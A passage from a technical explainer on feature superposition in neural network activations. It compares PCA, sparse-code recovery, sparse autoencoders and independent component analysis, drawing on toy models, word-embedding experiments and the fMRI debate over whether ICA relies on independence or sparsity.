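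| Fourth (tails) | $9/8$ |

The fourth cumulant, like the variance, is the same at every angle. Each projection has half the excess kurtosis of a single feature. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, and is zero for a Gaussian. A method that looks for the most heavy-tailed directions therefore can't identify the features here any better than PCA can, even though the features may be extremely heavy-tailed.

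Skewness depends on the angle and peaks at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the three feature directions, so the data contain the information needed to identify them. Two orthogonal axes cannot use all of that information. If the first axis points along $D_1$, the second is at 90 degrees, where the skewness is zero and the coefficient is $0.87\,(c_2 - c_3)$. Features 2 and 3 therefore have to share the second axis, with feature 2 in the positive direction and feature 3 in the negative.

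Using two non-orthogonal directions helps slightly. With $D_1$ and $D_2$ as the dictionary, feature 3 has to be written as $D_3 = -D_1 - D_2$, so the two coefficients are $c_1 - c_3$ and $c_2 - c_3$, and both change when feature 3 does.

### Reading the coefficients back

Even when the three directions are known, an activation does not determine a unique set of coefficients, because there are three unknowns and only two equations. Since $D_1 + D_2 + D_3 = 0$, adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. For example, if only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, every triple of the form $(1+t,\ t,\ t)$ reconstructs the activation exactly.

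The pseudoinverse, the standard tool of linear algebra for such problems, picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares. That is $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$, which spreads one active feature over all three coefficients. The alternative used in many toy networks, and close to what an SAE encoder does, is to take the dot product of the activation with each direction and apply ReLU. The two readouts compare as follows:

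| Features active at strength 1 | True coefficients | Pseudoinverse | Dot products, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ | $(1, 0, 0)$ |
| 1 and 2 | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

ReLU finds the right pair when features 1 and 2 are active at equal strength, but it can miss one when their strengths differ. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the dot product for feature 2 is $0.4 - 0.5$, which is negative, so the readout misses feature 2. When all three features are active at equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as when none are active. No decoder can distinguish these two cases, as Shi and colleagues point out.

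Whether ReLU beats a linear readout therefore depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. The best linear readout is the pseudoinverse plus a constant, and it leaves a third of each coefficient's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. For ReLU, adding up the errors over the possible combinations gives an unexplained fraction of

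$$\frac{p}{2} + \frac{p^2}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.5%, and it reaches one third at $p = 1/3$. Above $p = 1/3$ the linear readout does better, so nonlinearity helps only because the features are sparse.

Linear readouts work better for some purposes than the 95% bound for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions suggests. Suppose the directions are random and 20 features are active, all at strength 1. The active features then add interference to every dot product with a feature direction, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/768}$, or 0.16. This greatly reduces the explained variance, because the interference affects thousands of inactive features on every token, while each feature is active on only about one token in 800. But a threshold of ½ would still catch nearly all of the 20 active features, along with about 16 inactive ones. Someone who knows a feature's direction can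 therefore often detect it with a simple linear probe, even in heavy superposition. Detecting every feature this way would take 16,384 readouts, however, and a basis of 768 directions supplies only 768.

### When a sparse code is unique

A method that searches for the sparsest code can do better than one pass of dot products if the sparsest code is the right one. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) gives conditions for this using the spark of a dictionary, which it defines as the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent. If an activation has a code with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$ non-zero coefficients, no other code for it is as sparse.

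The proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) has two steps. First, if $c$ and $c'$ are different codes for the same activation, then $(c - c')D = 0$, so the non-zero entries of $c - c'$ select linearly dependent directions, and there must be at least $\mathrm{spark}(D)$ of these. Second, $c - c'$ can't have more non-zero entries than $c$ and $c'$ have together. So if $c$ has fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$ non-zero entries, $c'$ must have more than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$.

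In the three-vector example, any two directions are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. A code with one non-zero coefficient is therefore the unique sparsest code, but a code with two may not be. For example, $D_1 + D_2 = -D_3$, so when features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the sparsest code wrongly uses only feature 3, at strength −1. Requiring non-negative coefficients would rule out this code.

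In general the spark is at most $d+1$, and random Gaussian directions reach this with probability 1. At $d = 768$, codes with up to 384 non-zero coefficients would then be unique. But computing the spark of a given dictionary means checking every subset of its directions, which is hopeless at this scale. Mutual coherence, $\mu = \max_{i\neq j} |D_i \cdot D_j|$ for unit directions, is much easier to compute. It gives a sufficient condition for a code with $k$ non-zero coefficients to be the unique sparsest one:

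$$k < \tfrac12\Big(1 + \frac1\mu\Big).$$

Suppose $s$ directions are linearly dependent, so that $\sum_j a_j D_j = 0$, and let $a_i$ be the largest coefficient in magnitude. Taking the dot product with $D_i$ shows that $|a_i| \le (s-1)\,\mu\,|a_i|$, so $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$. In the example, $\mu = \tfrac12$, so the bound is 3, which equals the spark.

The coherence condition is very strict for large dictionaries. The coherence of $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions is at least $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$ (the Welch bound), which is 0.035 for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Even with the best possible dictionary of that size, the condition guarantees recovery for at most 14 active features. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.2, which lowers the limit to two, while a typical TopK SAE uses 64 active features.

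These limits apply to what can be proved from coherence, and sparse recovery often works well beyond them. Shi and colleagues summarise two results that show the gap between linear and sparse methods. A single fixed linear map can read every combination of $k$ active features to a given accuracy only if the width grows almost as fast as $k^2$. For suitable dictionaries, including random ones, minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients recovers all such combinations exactly with a width proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. With 20 active features out of 16,384, $k \ln(m/k)$ is about 134, well below 768, though the required width also depends on an unspecified constant factor. The second result also assumes that the activation is exactly a sparse sum of features.

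### What trained toy networks do

Three features can share a plane, and *Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to test whether a network will put them there. Each network takes a list $c$ of $m$ coefficients, each of which is zero with a fixed probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses $c$ to $x = cD$ in $d$ dimensions and reconstructs it as $xD^\top + b$, with or without a final ReLU. The training loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature.

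Without ReLU, the network keeps the $d$ most important features, gives them orthogonal directions and drops the rest, much as PCA would. The loss of the linear network behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert D_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,(D_i \cdot D_j)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. For three equally important features in a plane, keeping two orthogonal directions and dropping the third feature gives a loss of 1. Arranging three unit vectors in an equilateral triangle gives a loss of 1.5, because each of the six ordered pairs contributes ¼. Shortening the vectors to a squared length of ⅔ lowers the loss to 1, which is no better than dropping a feature.

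With ReLU and one active feature at a time, the second sum becomes $\sum_{i\ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D_i\cdot D_j + b_j)^2$. All the dot products in the triangle are negative, so with zero bias ReLU makes every term in this sum zero, and the total loss is zero. The paper therefore describes the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features.

Training bears this out, including the dependence on sparsity. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, a ReLU network trained on dense inputs behaved like the linear one and kept two features. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger run with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features settled into a few regular shapes. A feature's share of a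 dimension is

$$\frac{\lVert D_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat D_i\cdot D_j)^2},$$

where $\hat D_i$ is $D_i$ scaled to unit length. The shares clustered at ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. Three features with ⅔ of a dimension each fill the plane.

A network does not have to represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same ReLU network with equally important features and estimates how many are represented with a participation ratio computed from the lengths of their directions. If that number is at most $d$, the directions can be orthogonal. If it is between $d$ and $m$, some directions overlap and the network still leaves out some features. In the counting argument, $m$ should therefore be the number of features the model represents, which may be well below the number that would be useful to it.

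Correlated features may not be superposed with one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained a network with 20 features in 10 dimensions, split into two sets of ten, where all the features in a set are active on the same inputs. The network gave each set its own nearly orthogonal basis, so features shared directions with those in the other set but hardly at all with those in their own. The paper suggests that methods such as PCA might be justified on a narrow range of inputs where only one such set is active.

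PCA would not work as suggested on these data. On the inputs where a set is active, its ten coefficients are independent and have the same variance, so the variance is the same in every direction within the ten dimensions and PCA again cannot identify the feature directions. ICA could separate the coefficients because their distribution is not Gaussian. PCA would need features with clearly different variances as well as orthogonal directions.

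A network with too few dimensions can merge correlated features. If two features $a$ and $b$ tend to occur together and the network has only one direction for them, it stores their principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and discards their difference. No decomposition of the activations can then recover $a$ and $b$ separately, because the activations don't contain that difference. In networks with three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, no pair merged when features were active at most 5% of the time, and all three had merged by 25%.

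### Learning the directions from data

So far the directions were known, but with a real model, a method has only the activations and has to find both $D$ and $C$. If the three features in the plane never occur together, a plot of the activations shows their directions as three rays. When $k$ features are active on each token, the activations form $k$-dimensional regions, and a feature's direction is where the regions that involve it intersect. If the activations are exact sparse sums, the codes are sparse enough, and every combination of features occurs on enough tokens, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and length of its directions. Real data never come close to covering every combination, so useful guarantees have to assume something about how the features are distributed.

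The available guarantees for SAEs are conditional. Shi and colleagues report that one SAE variant provably recovers the true features if the activations follow a particular generative model, while an analysis of standard SAEs found that their optimal solutions do so only under stringent sparsity conditions. Shi and colleagues add that researchers must check such a theorem's assumptions before applying it to a real model, and that a latent with a recognisable label is no evidence that those assumptions hold.

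The three-vector example shows how an SAE can learn a wrong latent even with perfect reconstruction. Suppose features 1 and 2, each of strength 1 when present, are sometimes active together, and the SAE has room for a fourth latent. With the true dictionary, representing the pair takes two latents and adds 2 to the L1 penalty. But $D_1 + D_2$ has length 1, so a single latent in that direction can reconstruct the pair and add only 1. Reconstruction is equally good and both the L1 penalty and the L0 are lower, so the SAE achieves a lower loss with a latent for "1 and 2 together", which is not one of the model's features. The effect doesn't depend on superposition. Two orthogonal features of strength 1 add 2 to the L1 penalty as separate latents and $\sqrt2$ as a combined latent.

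A dictionary can score well on the usual tests without recovering the model's features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from a random starting point. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Their nearly random directions cannot have recovered the model's features, so those evaluations must also be measuring something else.

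SAE training is also unlikely to be the only source of the trouble. A Stanford AI Lab post describes a version of K-SVD that takes eight minutes on language model activations, compared with an estimated 30 days for the standard implementation, so scale is now a much weaker objection to K-SVD. The faster version performed about as well as SAEs on all six measures of SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The post suggests that two such different procedures may score similarly because both are near the limit of what the data allow. The similarity could also arise because both are designed to find sparse reconstructions, which biases them towards combined latents.

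### What a basis can still do

The counting argument applies to a model that stores features as directions that add together, with many more features than dimensions. If the model stores $d$ or fewer features in orthogonal directions, a rotation can separate them, however polysemantic the neurons look. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on orthogonal axes that are turned by 45 degrees, so that both neurons respond to both features. Turning the axes back restores the original code. How far large language models resemble the toy networks is an open question, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what carries over.

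Superposition is an obstacle only to the classical form of ICA. Wang and Seigal (2024) extend the theory to more independent sources than dimensions in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. In the classical case, the data determine the source directions if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal prove a corresponding condition for the overcomplete case, use it to build an algorithm, and test the algorithm on synthetic data and two real datasets.

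Some of these methods can still find only a limited number of sources. The algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) recovers the matrices $D_j^\top D_j$ instead of the directions, and it works only if these matrices are linearly independent. Symmetric $d \times d$ matrices form a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$, so the algorithm can handle at most that many sources, which is 295,296 for $d = 768$ and three for $d = 2$.

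The three-vector example is exactly at this limit, and it shows that linear independence is not enough. Its three matrices span all symmetric $2\times2$ matrices, including the matrix for any other direction, so the span alone cannot identify the true three. Skewness can identify them if the coefficients are skewed. If the coefficients were symmetric about zero, the third and fifth cumulants would vanish, and the sixth would be the lowest that depends on the angle. It varies by only 10% either side of its average, and high cumulants take a lot of data to estimate. Overcomplete ICA also assumes that sources are independent, but features of text, such as French words and French place names, are correlated.

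Ordinary complete bases can also separate features better than the counting argument seems to suggest. The argument limits how many features a basis can isolate, but not how well it isolates them. In the example, the coefficient on an axis along $D_1$ is $c_1 - \tfrac12(c_2 + c_3)$. This is positive only if feature 1 is active, so checking for a positive value detects that feature with no false positives, although this test can miss the feature when the others are strong. A negative value can come from feature 2, feature 3 or both. On the other axis, features 2 and 3 have opposite signs, so counting the two directions of each axis separately raises the limit from $d$ to $2d$.

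With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a complete basis could align with at most 768 of them, or just under 5%. Whether these include the features a researcher cares about depends on the method's objective. PCA maximizes variance, so it favours features that are frequent, strong or correlated with many others, and the rest appear only in mixtures.

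## What does independent component analysis find that PCA misses?

PCA uses only the variances and covariances of the activations, which are often not enough to identify features. When two independent features point 60 degrees apart, for example, PCA returns their sum and difference. Independent component analysis (ICA) also uses the shape of the distribution along each direction, such as how heavy its tails are, and recovers the two features from the same data. Much of the evidence on what ICA finds in language comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent word meanings.

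### The mixing model

Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. For activations, the model is

$$x = cD,$$

where $x$ is a centred activation, $c$ holds $d$ unknown coefficients (the voices), and $D$ is an unknown invertible $d \times d$ dictionary. Classical ICA therefore returns at most $d$ components, with the consequences for superposed features that follow from any complete basis.

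The model assumes that the coefficients are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. For example, if $c_1$ is symmetric about zero and $c_2$ is its square, the two are uncorrelated even though $c_1$ determines $c_2$.

### Whitening leaves a rotation to find

After centring $X$, ICA whitens it. Let $U$ be the matrix with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as its columns, and $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The whitened activations are

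$$Z = X U \Lambda^{-1/2}.$$

The whitened data $Z$ are the PCA coefficients, each rescaled to variance 1. They are uncorrelated, so $Z^\top Z/n = I$. But for any orthogonal matrix $R$, the coefficients $C = ZR$ also satisfy $C^\top C/n = R^\top R = I$. Every rotation of the whitened data is therefore also white, and the covariance matrix does not determine which one to use. The covariance matrix contains $d(d+1)/2$ distinct numbers, while $D$ has $d^2$ entries. The difference, $d(d-1)/2$, is the number of angles that specify a rotation in $d$ dimensions. For 300-dimensional embeddings, that leaves 44,850 angles to find.

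Independent coefficients with variance 1 are white, so one of these rotations must give the true coefficients. ICA searches for that rotation, $R$, and the dictionary is then $D = R^\top \Lambda^{1/2} U^\top$.

In the 60-degree example, if $c_1$ and $c_2$ have variance 1, whitening rescales PCA's two components to $(c_1+c_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(c_1-c_2)/\sqrt2$. A 45-degree rotation then gives $c_1$ and $c_2$. This rotation is in the whitened space, so the recovered directions can still be 60 degrees apart in the original space.

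Whitening also makes ICA insensitive to the scale of the original axes. Multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix only rotates the whitened data, which leaves the independent components the same. An outlier dimension can dominate the first principal component, but its large variance gives it no extra weight in ICA. However, whitening also amplifies directions of tiny variance, including those that contain only noise.

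### Why mixtures look more Gaussian

To choose the rotation, ICA relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture of sources will usually look more Gaussian than the sources themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for single sources. Two common measures of departure from a Gaussian, for a coefficient with mean 0 and variance 1, are

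$$\text{skewness} = E[c^3], \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = E[c^4] - 3 .$$

Skewness is positive when the upper tail is longer than the lower one. Sparse features have very high skewness and excess kurtosis. For example, a feature that is present on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, has a skewness of 9.8 and an excess kurtosis of 95.

Now consider a mixture $y = \sum_j w_j c_j$ of independent sources, with $\sum_j w_j^2 = 1$ so that its variance is still 1. Its excess kurtosis is

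$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \sum_j w_j^4\,\mathrm{kurt}(c_j).$$

An equal mixture of two such features has half the kurtosis of either one, and an equal mixture of ten has a tenth, or 9.5. The fourth powers of the weights add up to 1 if a single source has all the weight, and to less than 1 otherwise, so no mixture can have a kurtosis further from zero than that of the most extreme source.

### The FastICA update

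Kurtosis is a fragile measure because it uses fourth powers. If one activation out of 100,000 lies 100 standard deviations out, it adds 1,000 to the estimate. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can be turned into a measure for ICA (a contrast), including functions that are robust to outliers. A common choice is

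$$J(y) = \big(E[\log\cosh y] - E[\log\cosh \nu]\big)^2,$$

where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable and the second expectation is about 0.375. For large values $\log\cosh y$ grows only like $|y|$, so the same outlier adds just 0.001 to the average.

FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, finds one direction $w$ in the whitened space as follows:

1. Start from a random unit vector $w$.
2. Compute the coefficient $y = zw$ for every whitened activation $z$, written as a row.
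3. Replace $w$ with $E[z^\top \tanh y] - E[1-\tanh^2 y]\,w$.
4. Rescale $w$ to length 1, and repeat from step 2 until only its sign changes, if anything.

The function $\tanh$ is the derivative of $\log\cosh$, and step 3 is an approximate Newton step towards a maximum or minimum of $E[\log\cosh y]$. To find all $d$ directions, the algorithm updates $d$ vectors, the columns of $R$, and makes them orthogonal to one another after each step.

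The kurtosis version shows why so few steps can be enough. It uses $y^3$ instead of $\tanh y$, so step 3 becomes $E[z^\top y^3] - 3w$. If the current direction gives source $j$ a weight of $w_j$, the update changes it to $\mathrm{kurt}(c_j)\,w_j^3$ before rescaling. Suppose two sources have equal kurtosis and start with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The ratio of the weights grows from 1.33 to 2.4, then 13, then about 2,400, so after three steps the direction is almost exactly that of the first source.

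### What the data can identify

The identifiability theorem for ICA applies to data that follow the mixing model exactly, with independent sources and an invertible $D$. If at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine every source and its direction, except for order, sign and scale. These remain ambiguous because the data stay the same if the sources and their directions are reordered together, or if a source is multiplied by a nonzero constant and its direction is divided by the same constant. In practice, ICA fixes the scale by giving every source variance 1.

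The condition that at most one source is Gaussian is necessary because two independent Gaussian coefficients of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The proof that it is sufficient uses a result from the 1950s by Darmois and Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent quantities are independent, any quantity that appears in both sums is Gaussian. A rotation that does more than reorder sources or flip their signs must put at least two of them into more than one sum. If the sums were still independent, those sources would all have to be Gaussian, but the condition allows at most one.

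PCA has no comparable guarantee, since it can recover the sources only if their directions happen to be orthogonal.

### Word embeddings with a cars axis and an Italian axis

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tested ICA on static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. They trained 300-dimensional embeddings on an English corpus of 17 million tokens, using an algorithm that learns to predict the words near each word. They then ran FastICA with the log-cosh contrast function for up to 10,000 iterations. Log-cosh ignores the sign of a coefficient, so they afterwards flipped any axis with negative skewness to make its longer tail positive.

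Many of the axes have an obvious theme. The top words on one are "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and on another "cars", "car" and "ferrari". The word "ferrari" also has a large coefficient on an axis whose top word is "italian". Similarly, "kurosawa" has large coefficients on a film axis and a Japanese one, and "sushi" has them on the Japanese axis and the dishes axis. No word has large coefficients on both the dishes axis and the cars axis.

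The control was whitened PCA, whose coefficients differ from ICA's only by a rotation, so every cosine similarity between words is the same in both. Words spread out fairly evenly along most PCA axes, but along ICA axes they form spikes, with most words near zero and a few far out. The first few PCA axes mainly encoded how common a word is, while the ICA axes were not markedly biased toward word frequency.

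FastICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so finding spiky axes is only weak evidence of real structure in the data. When there are too many dimensions for the number of data points, it can find spiky axes even in pure noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore looked for the same axes in embeddings trained on separate data.

### The same axes in other languages and models

For this test, Yamagiwa and colleagues took 300-dimensional embeddings that another group had trained separately for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They selected 50,000 words in each language and fitted ICA to each language separately. They used a dictionary only afterwards, to match axes between languages. For English and Spanish, they correlated every English axis with every Spanish axis over 11,965 translation pairs, then paired axes greedily, starting with the highest correlation.

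The matched ICA axes correlated strongly with their partners and hardly at all with other axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals were among the best matches across all seven languages. Greedy matching favours high correlations even between unrelated axes, but the same procedure produced much weaker matches for PCA.

A translation test gives a more sober measure of the agreement. After matching the axes, Yamagiwa and colleagues looked up the nearest foreign word to each English one, for five European languages. The figures are the percentages of correct translations:

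| Method | Original embeddings | After a random linear distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fitted to translation pairs | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Rotation, fitted to translation pairs | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA found the right word about 20 times as often as PCA, so the shared axes are real. But it was still wrong four times out of five, while a linear map fitted to translation pairs was usually right. The paper calls ICA comparable to the supervised baselines, but this is true only of the rotation baseline, and only after the distortion. That comparison favours ICA because its whitening step undoes the distortion, which a rotation cannot do. ICA also needed translation pairs to match its axes, though not to fit them.

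Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied ICA to contextual activations from BERT, a transformer language model from 2018. They ran sentences through the model, collected 768-dimensional vectors for 100,000 tokens, and matched the ICA axes of these vectors to those of the English word embeddings. They again found axes for first names, ships and the sea, and numbers. The coefficient on the sea axis varied with context, from large for "shore" meaning a coast to nearly zero for "shore" in "shore up".

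They also took the activations just before the final layer of five image models, for 100,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. In several of the models, photographs of bottles and beer scored high on an axis that matched a word-embedding axis whose words included "beer" and "wine". One of the image models had also learned from captions, which could explain its match with words, but two others trained without captions also matched well. PCA axes again corresponded less clearly.

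### Tests of interpretability

Word intrusion is a standard test of whether an axis has a clear meaning. The researcher takes the top few words on the axis, adds one that does not belong, and checks how easy it is to spot. For example, "hamster" stands out among the top words "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os".

Yamagiwa and colleagues scored this without human judges. They divided the average distance from the top five words to the intruder by the average distance among the top words. ICA scored 1.57, varimax (an older rotation method from factor analysis) 1.26, and PCA 1.13. The score measures how tightly the top words cluster in the embedding, which is only indirect evidence that a person would see a common theme.

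The varimax result also shows that the contrast function and the optimisation may matter. The paper's appendix implies that, on whitened data, varimax maximises the sum of fourth powers of the coefficients, or equivalently their total kurtosis. It is therefore close to a kurtosis version of ICA, yet it scored well below the log-cosh version. ICA's score also rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000. The paper treats this change as minor, but it is about half of ICA's lead over varimax.

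Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, a paper that appeared at the LREC-COLING conference in 2024, used human and machine judges. They trained 512-dimensional embeddings on the One Billion Word Benchmark, most of which is news and parliamentary text, and tested both ends of every component. Each question showed four of the most extreme words at one end and an intruder from another component. The number of correct answers out of 1,024 was:

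| Judge | Original dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | 317 | not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

A person who guessed at random would get about 205 answers right. If people either recognised the theme or guessed, their score for ICA implies that they recognised about 276 of the 1,024 ends. Most components have only one meaningful end, so people recognised a theme in roughly half of the 512 components. The same calculation gives 141 ends for the original dimensions.

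For about 70% of the components, most of the words on which that component was the strongest lay on the same side of zero. ICA allows negative coefficients, but most of its components in these embeddings behaved like features that are either present or absent. Musil and Mareček suspect that the remaining components are mostly noise, which would explain why some had no recognisable theme.

They also showed that components can be combined. Multiplying each word's coefficients for sound and animals ranked "growl", "barking" and "purr" highest, while sound and doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak". One component was narrower than a general concept, though, and grouped the surnames of famous people called David, presumably because the corpus contained so much news.

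### How many coefficients a word needs

If ICA axes match the features of words, a few coefficients should preserve most of a word's meaning. Yamagiwa and colleagues set all but the $k$ largest coefficients of each word to zero and tested the resulting vectors on analogies and human ratings of word similarity. In the table, analogy scores are the share of questions with the right answer among the ten nearest words, and similarity scores are rank correlations with the human ratings.

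| $k$ | Analogies: PCA | Analogies: ICA | Similarity: PCA | Similarity: ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

On average, ten ICA coefficients retained about two thirds of the full embedding's score on analogies and four fifths on similarity, but results varied widely between tasks. With ten coefficients, ICA scored 0.90 on the capitals of well-known countries, compared with 0.97 for the full embedding, but only 0.02 on turning adjectives into adverbs, compared with 0.13. Whitening also lowered the full embeddings' analogy score from 0.62 to 0.54.

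### Components that are not independent

Real features of words are not independent, so the identifiability theorem does not strictly apply to any of these results. FastICA returns the least Gaussian coefficients it can find, whether or not independent ones exist. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) measures the remaining dependence between two coefficients $c_i$ and $c_j$ as $E[c_i^2 c_j^2]$. This equals 1 for independent coefficients of variance 1, and exceeds 1 if the two tend to be large on the same words.

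The value was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and another about beer, but 0.99 for the dishes axis and one about statesmen and philosophers. It was 2.32 for an axis about DNA and another about acids, largely because of words such as "ribose" that belong to both subjects. Oyama and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini which of two axes was closer in meaning to a given one. It chose the most strongly dependent axis 69% of the time and a weakly dependent one 27% of the time. When the fifth most dependent axis took the place of the most dependent one, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The dependence between axes therefore reflects the meaning of the words to some extent.

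ICA returns its axes in an arbitrary order, so their order doesn't show which ones are related. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) puts related axes next to each other by treating them as cities in a travelling salesman problem. It represents each axis by the average vector of its top 100 words and looks for the route with the highest total similarity between neighbours. On 300-dimensional embeddings, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring axes was 0.244, compared with 0.017 when they were sorted by skewness. One stretch of the route ran from eastern Europe through Germany, France, Canada and Australia to English towns and then football. Merging neighbouring axes gave lower-dimensional embeddings that performed as well as PCA's or better at most sizes.

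Dependence between features can also distort the components themselves. ICA coefficients are uncorrelated by construction, so if two features are correlated, no pair of components can match both exactly. For sparse features the damage may be small. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of tokens, and the second occurs on one in five of the tokens that have the first. This is 20 times the rate expected by chance, but the correlation between the features is only 0.19. Two uncorrelated coefficients can then each correlate at 0.995 with a different one of the features, although FastICA is not guaranteed to find them.

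### Independence or sparsity?

Neuroscientists use ICA to split functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings into overlapping patterns of brain activity, and they had already debated whether independence explains why it works. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, pointed out that there is no physical reason for such patterns to be independent. They attributed the success of two ICA algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, to the sparsity of the patterns.

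If two features are each present on 1% of tokens, independence requires them to coincide on one token in 10,000. If they never coincide, they are strictly dependent, but only one token in 10,000 has to change to make them independent. Sparse features that rarely overlap are therefore nearly independent. To test whether ICA relies on sparsity or independence, Daubechies and colleagues simulated pairs of components with an active region (a "box") of varying size against a background, and reported that the algorithms worked for small boxes but failed for larger ones.

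Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, disputed this interpretation. The sources with medium and large boxes had an excess kurtosis near zero, like a Gaussian, and two peaks, so algorithms designed for a single peak with heavy tails were bound to struggle. They generated independent sources with the same distributions and added a fourth case, a very large box. They also ran ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that can adapt to other distributions. An error of 0 means perfect separation, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as good:

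| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did best with the very large box, where the sources were active almost everywhere and so were hardly sparse. The flexible algorithm separated all four pairs. These results are good evidence that ICA does not need sparsity, and that FastICA's failures occurred because its contrast function did not suit the data.

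The rebuttal doesn't remove the difficulty for language, however. A source that is active almost everywhere is inactive on a few points, and after centring, those points form a heavy tail like that of a rare feature. FastICA picks out directions with such tails whether or not the sources are independent. In the word embeddings, every ICA axis in all seven languages had positive excess kurtosis, with a median of 30 in English and 12 in Chinese. Sparse, interpretable axes would be expected there whether ICA was recovering independent sources or only finding sparse directions, so they can't establish that the underlying features are independent. On such data, ICA favours sparsity much as an SAE does, although the SAE's training objective rewards it explicitly.

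### Why static embeddings are an easier case

A static embedding summarises a word's use over a whole corpus, so it mainly represents the word's meaning and usage. A language model's activation also has to represent the surrounding text and whatever the model needs to predict the next token. The BERT experiment only partly addresses this difference. It matched BERT's axes to those of static embeddings by correlating them over shared words, so it could find only axes related to word identity. An axis for something like "inside a quotation" would have had no counterpart, and at most 300 of BERT's 768 axes were matched.

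ICA also needs more data for larger models. The risk of finding spikes in noise depends on the ratio of dimensions to data points, which was 0.006 for the seven languages. Keeping that ratio at a width of 4,096 would require about 680,000 activations. Oyama and colleagues warn that ICA may not converge in a practical time on very large datasets.

Even when FastICA converges, its components can differ between runs because it starts from random vectors. Musil and Mareček compared two runs on the same embeddings and found that a large proportion of the components in one run, but not all, correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) groups the components from several runs into clusters and interprets the one at the centre of each. This helps separate components that recur from those that depend on the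 random start. The check matters more for activations whose features nobody knows in advance.

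## What does requiring non-negative coefficients change?

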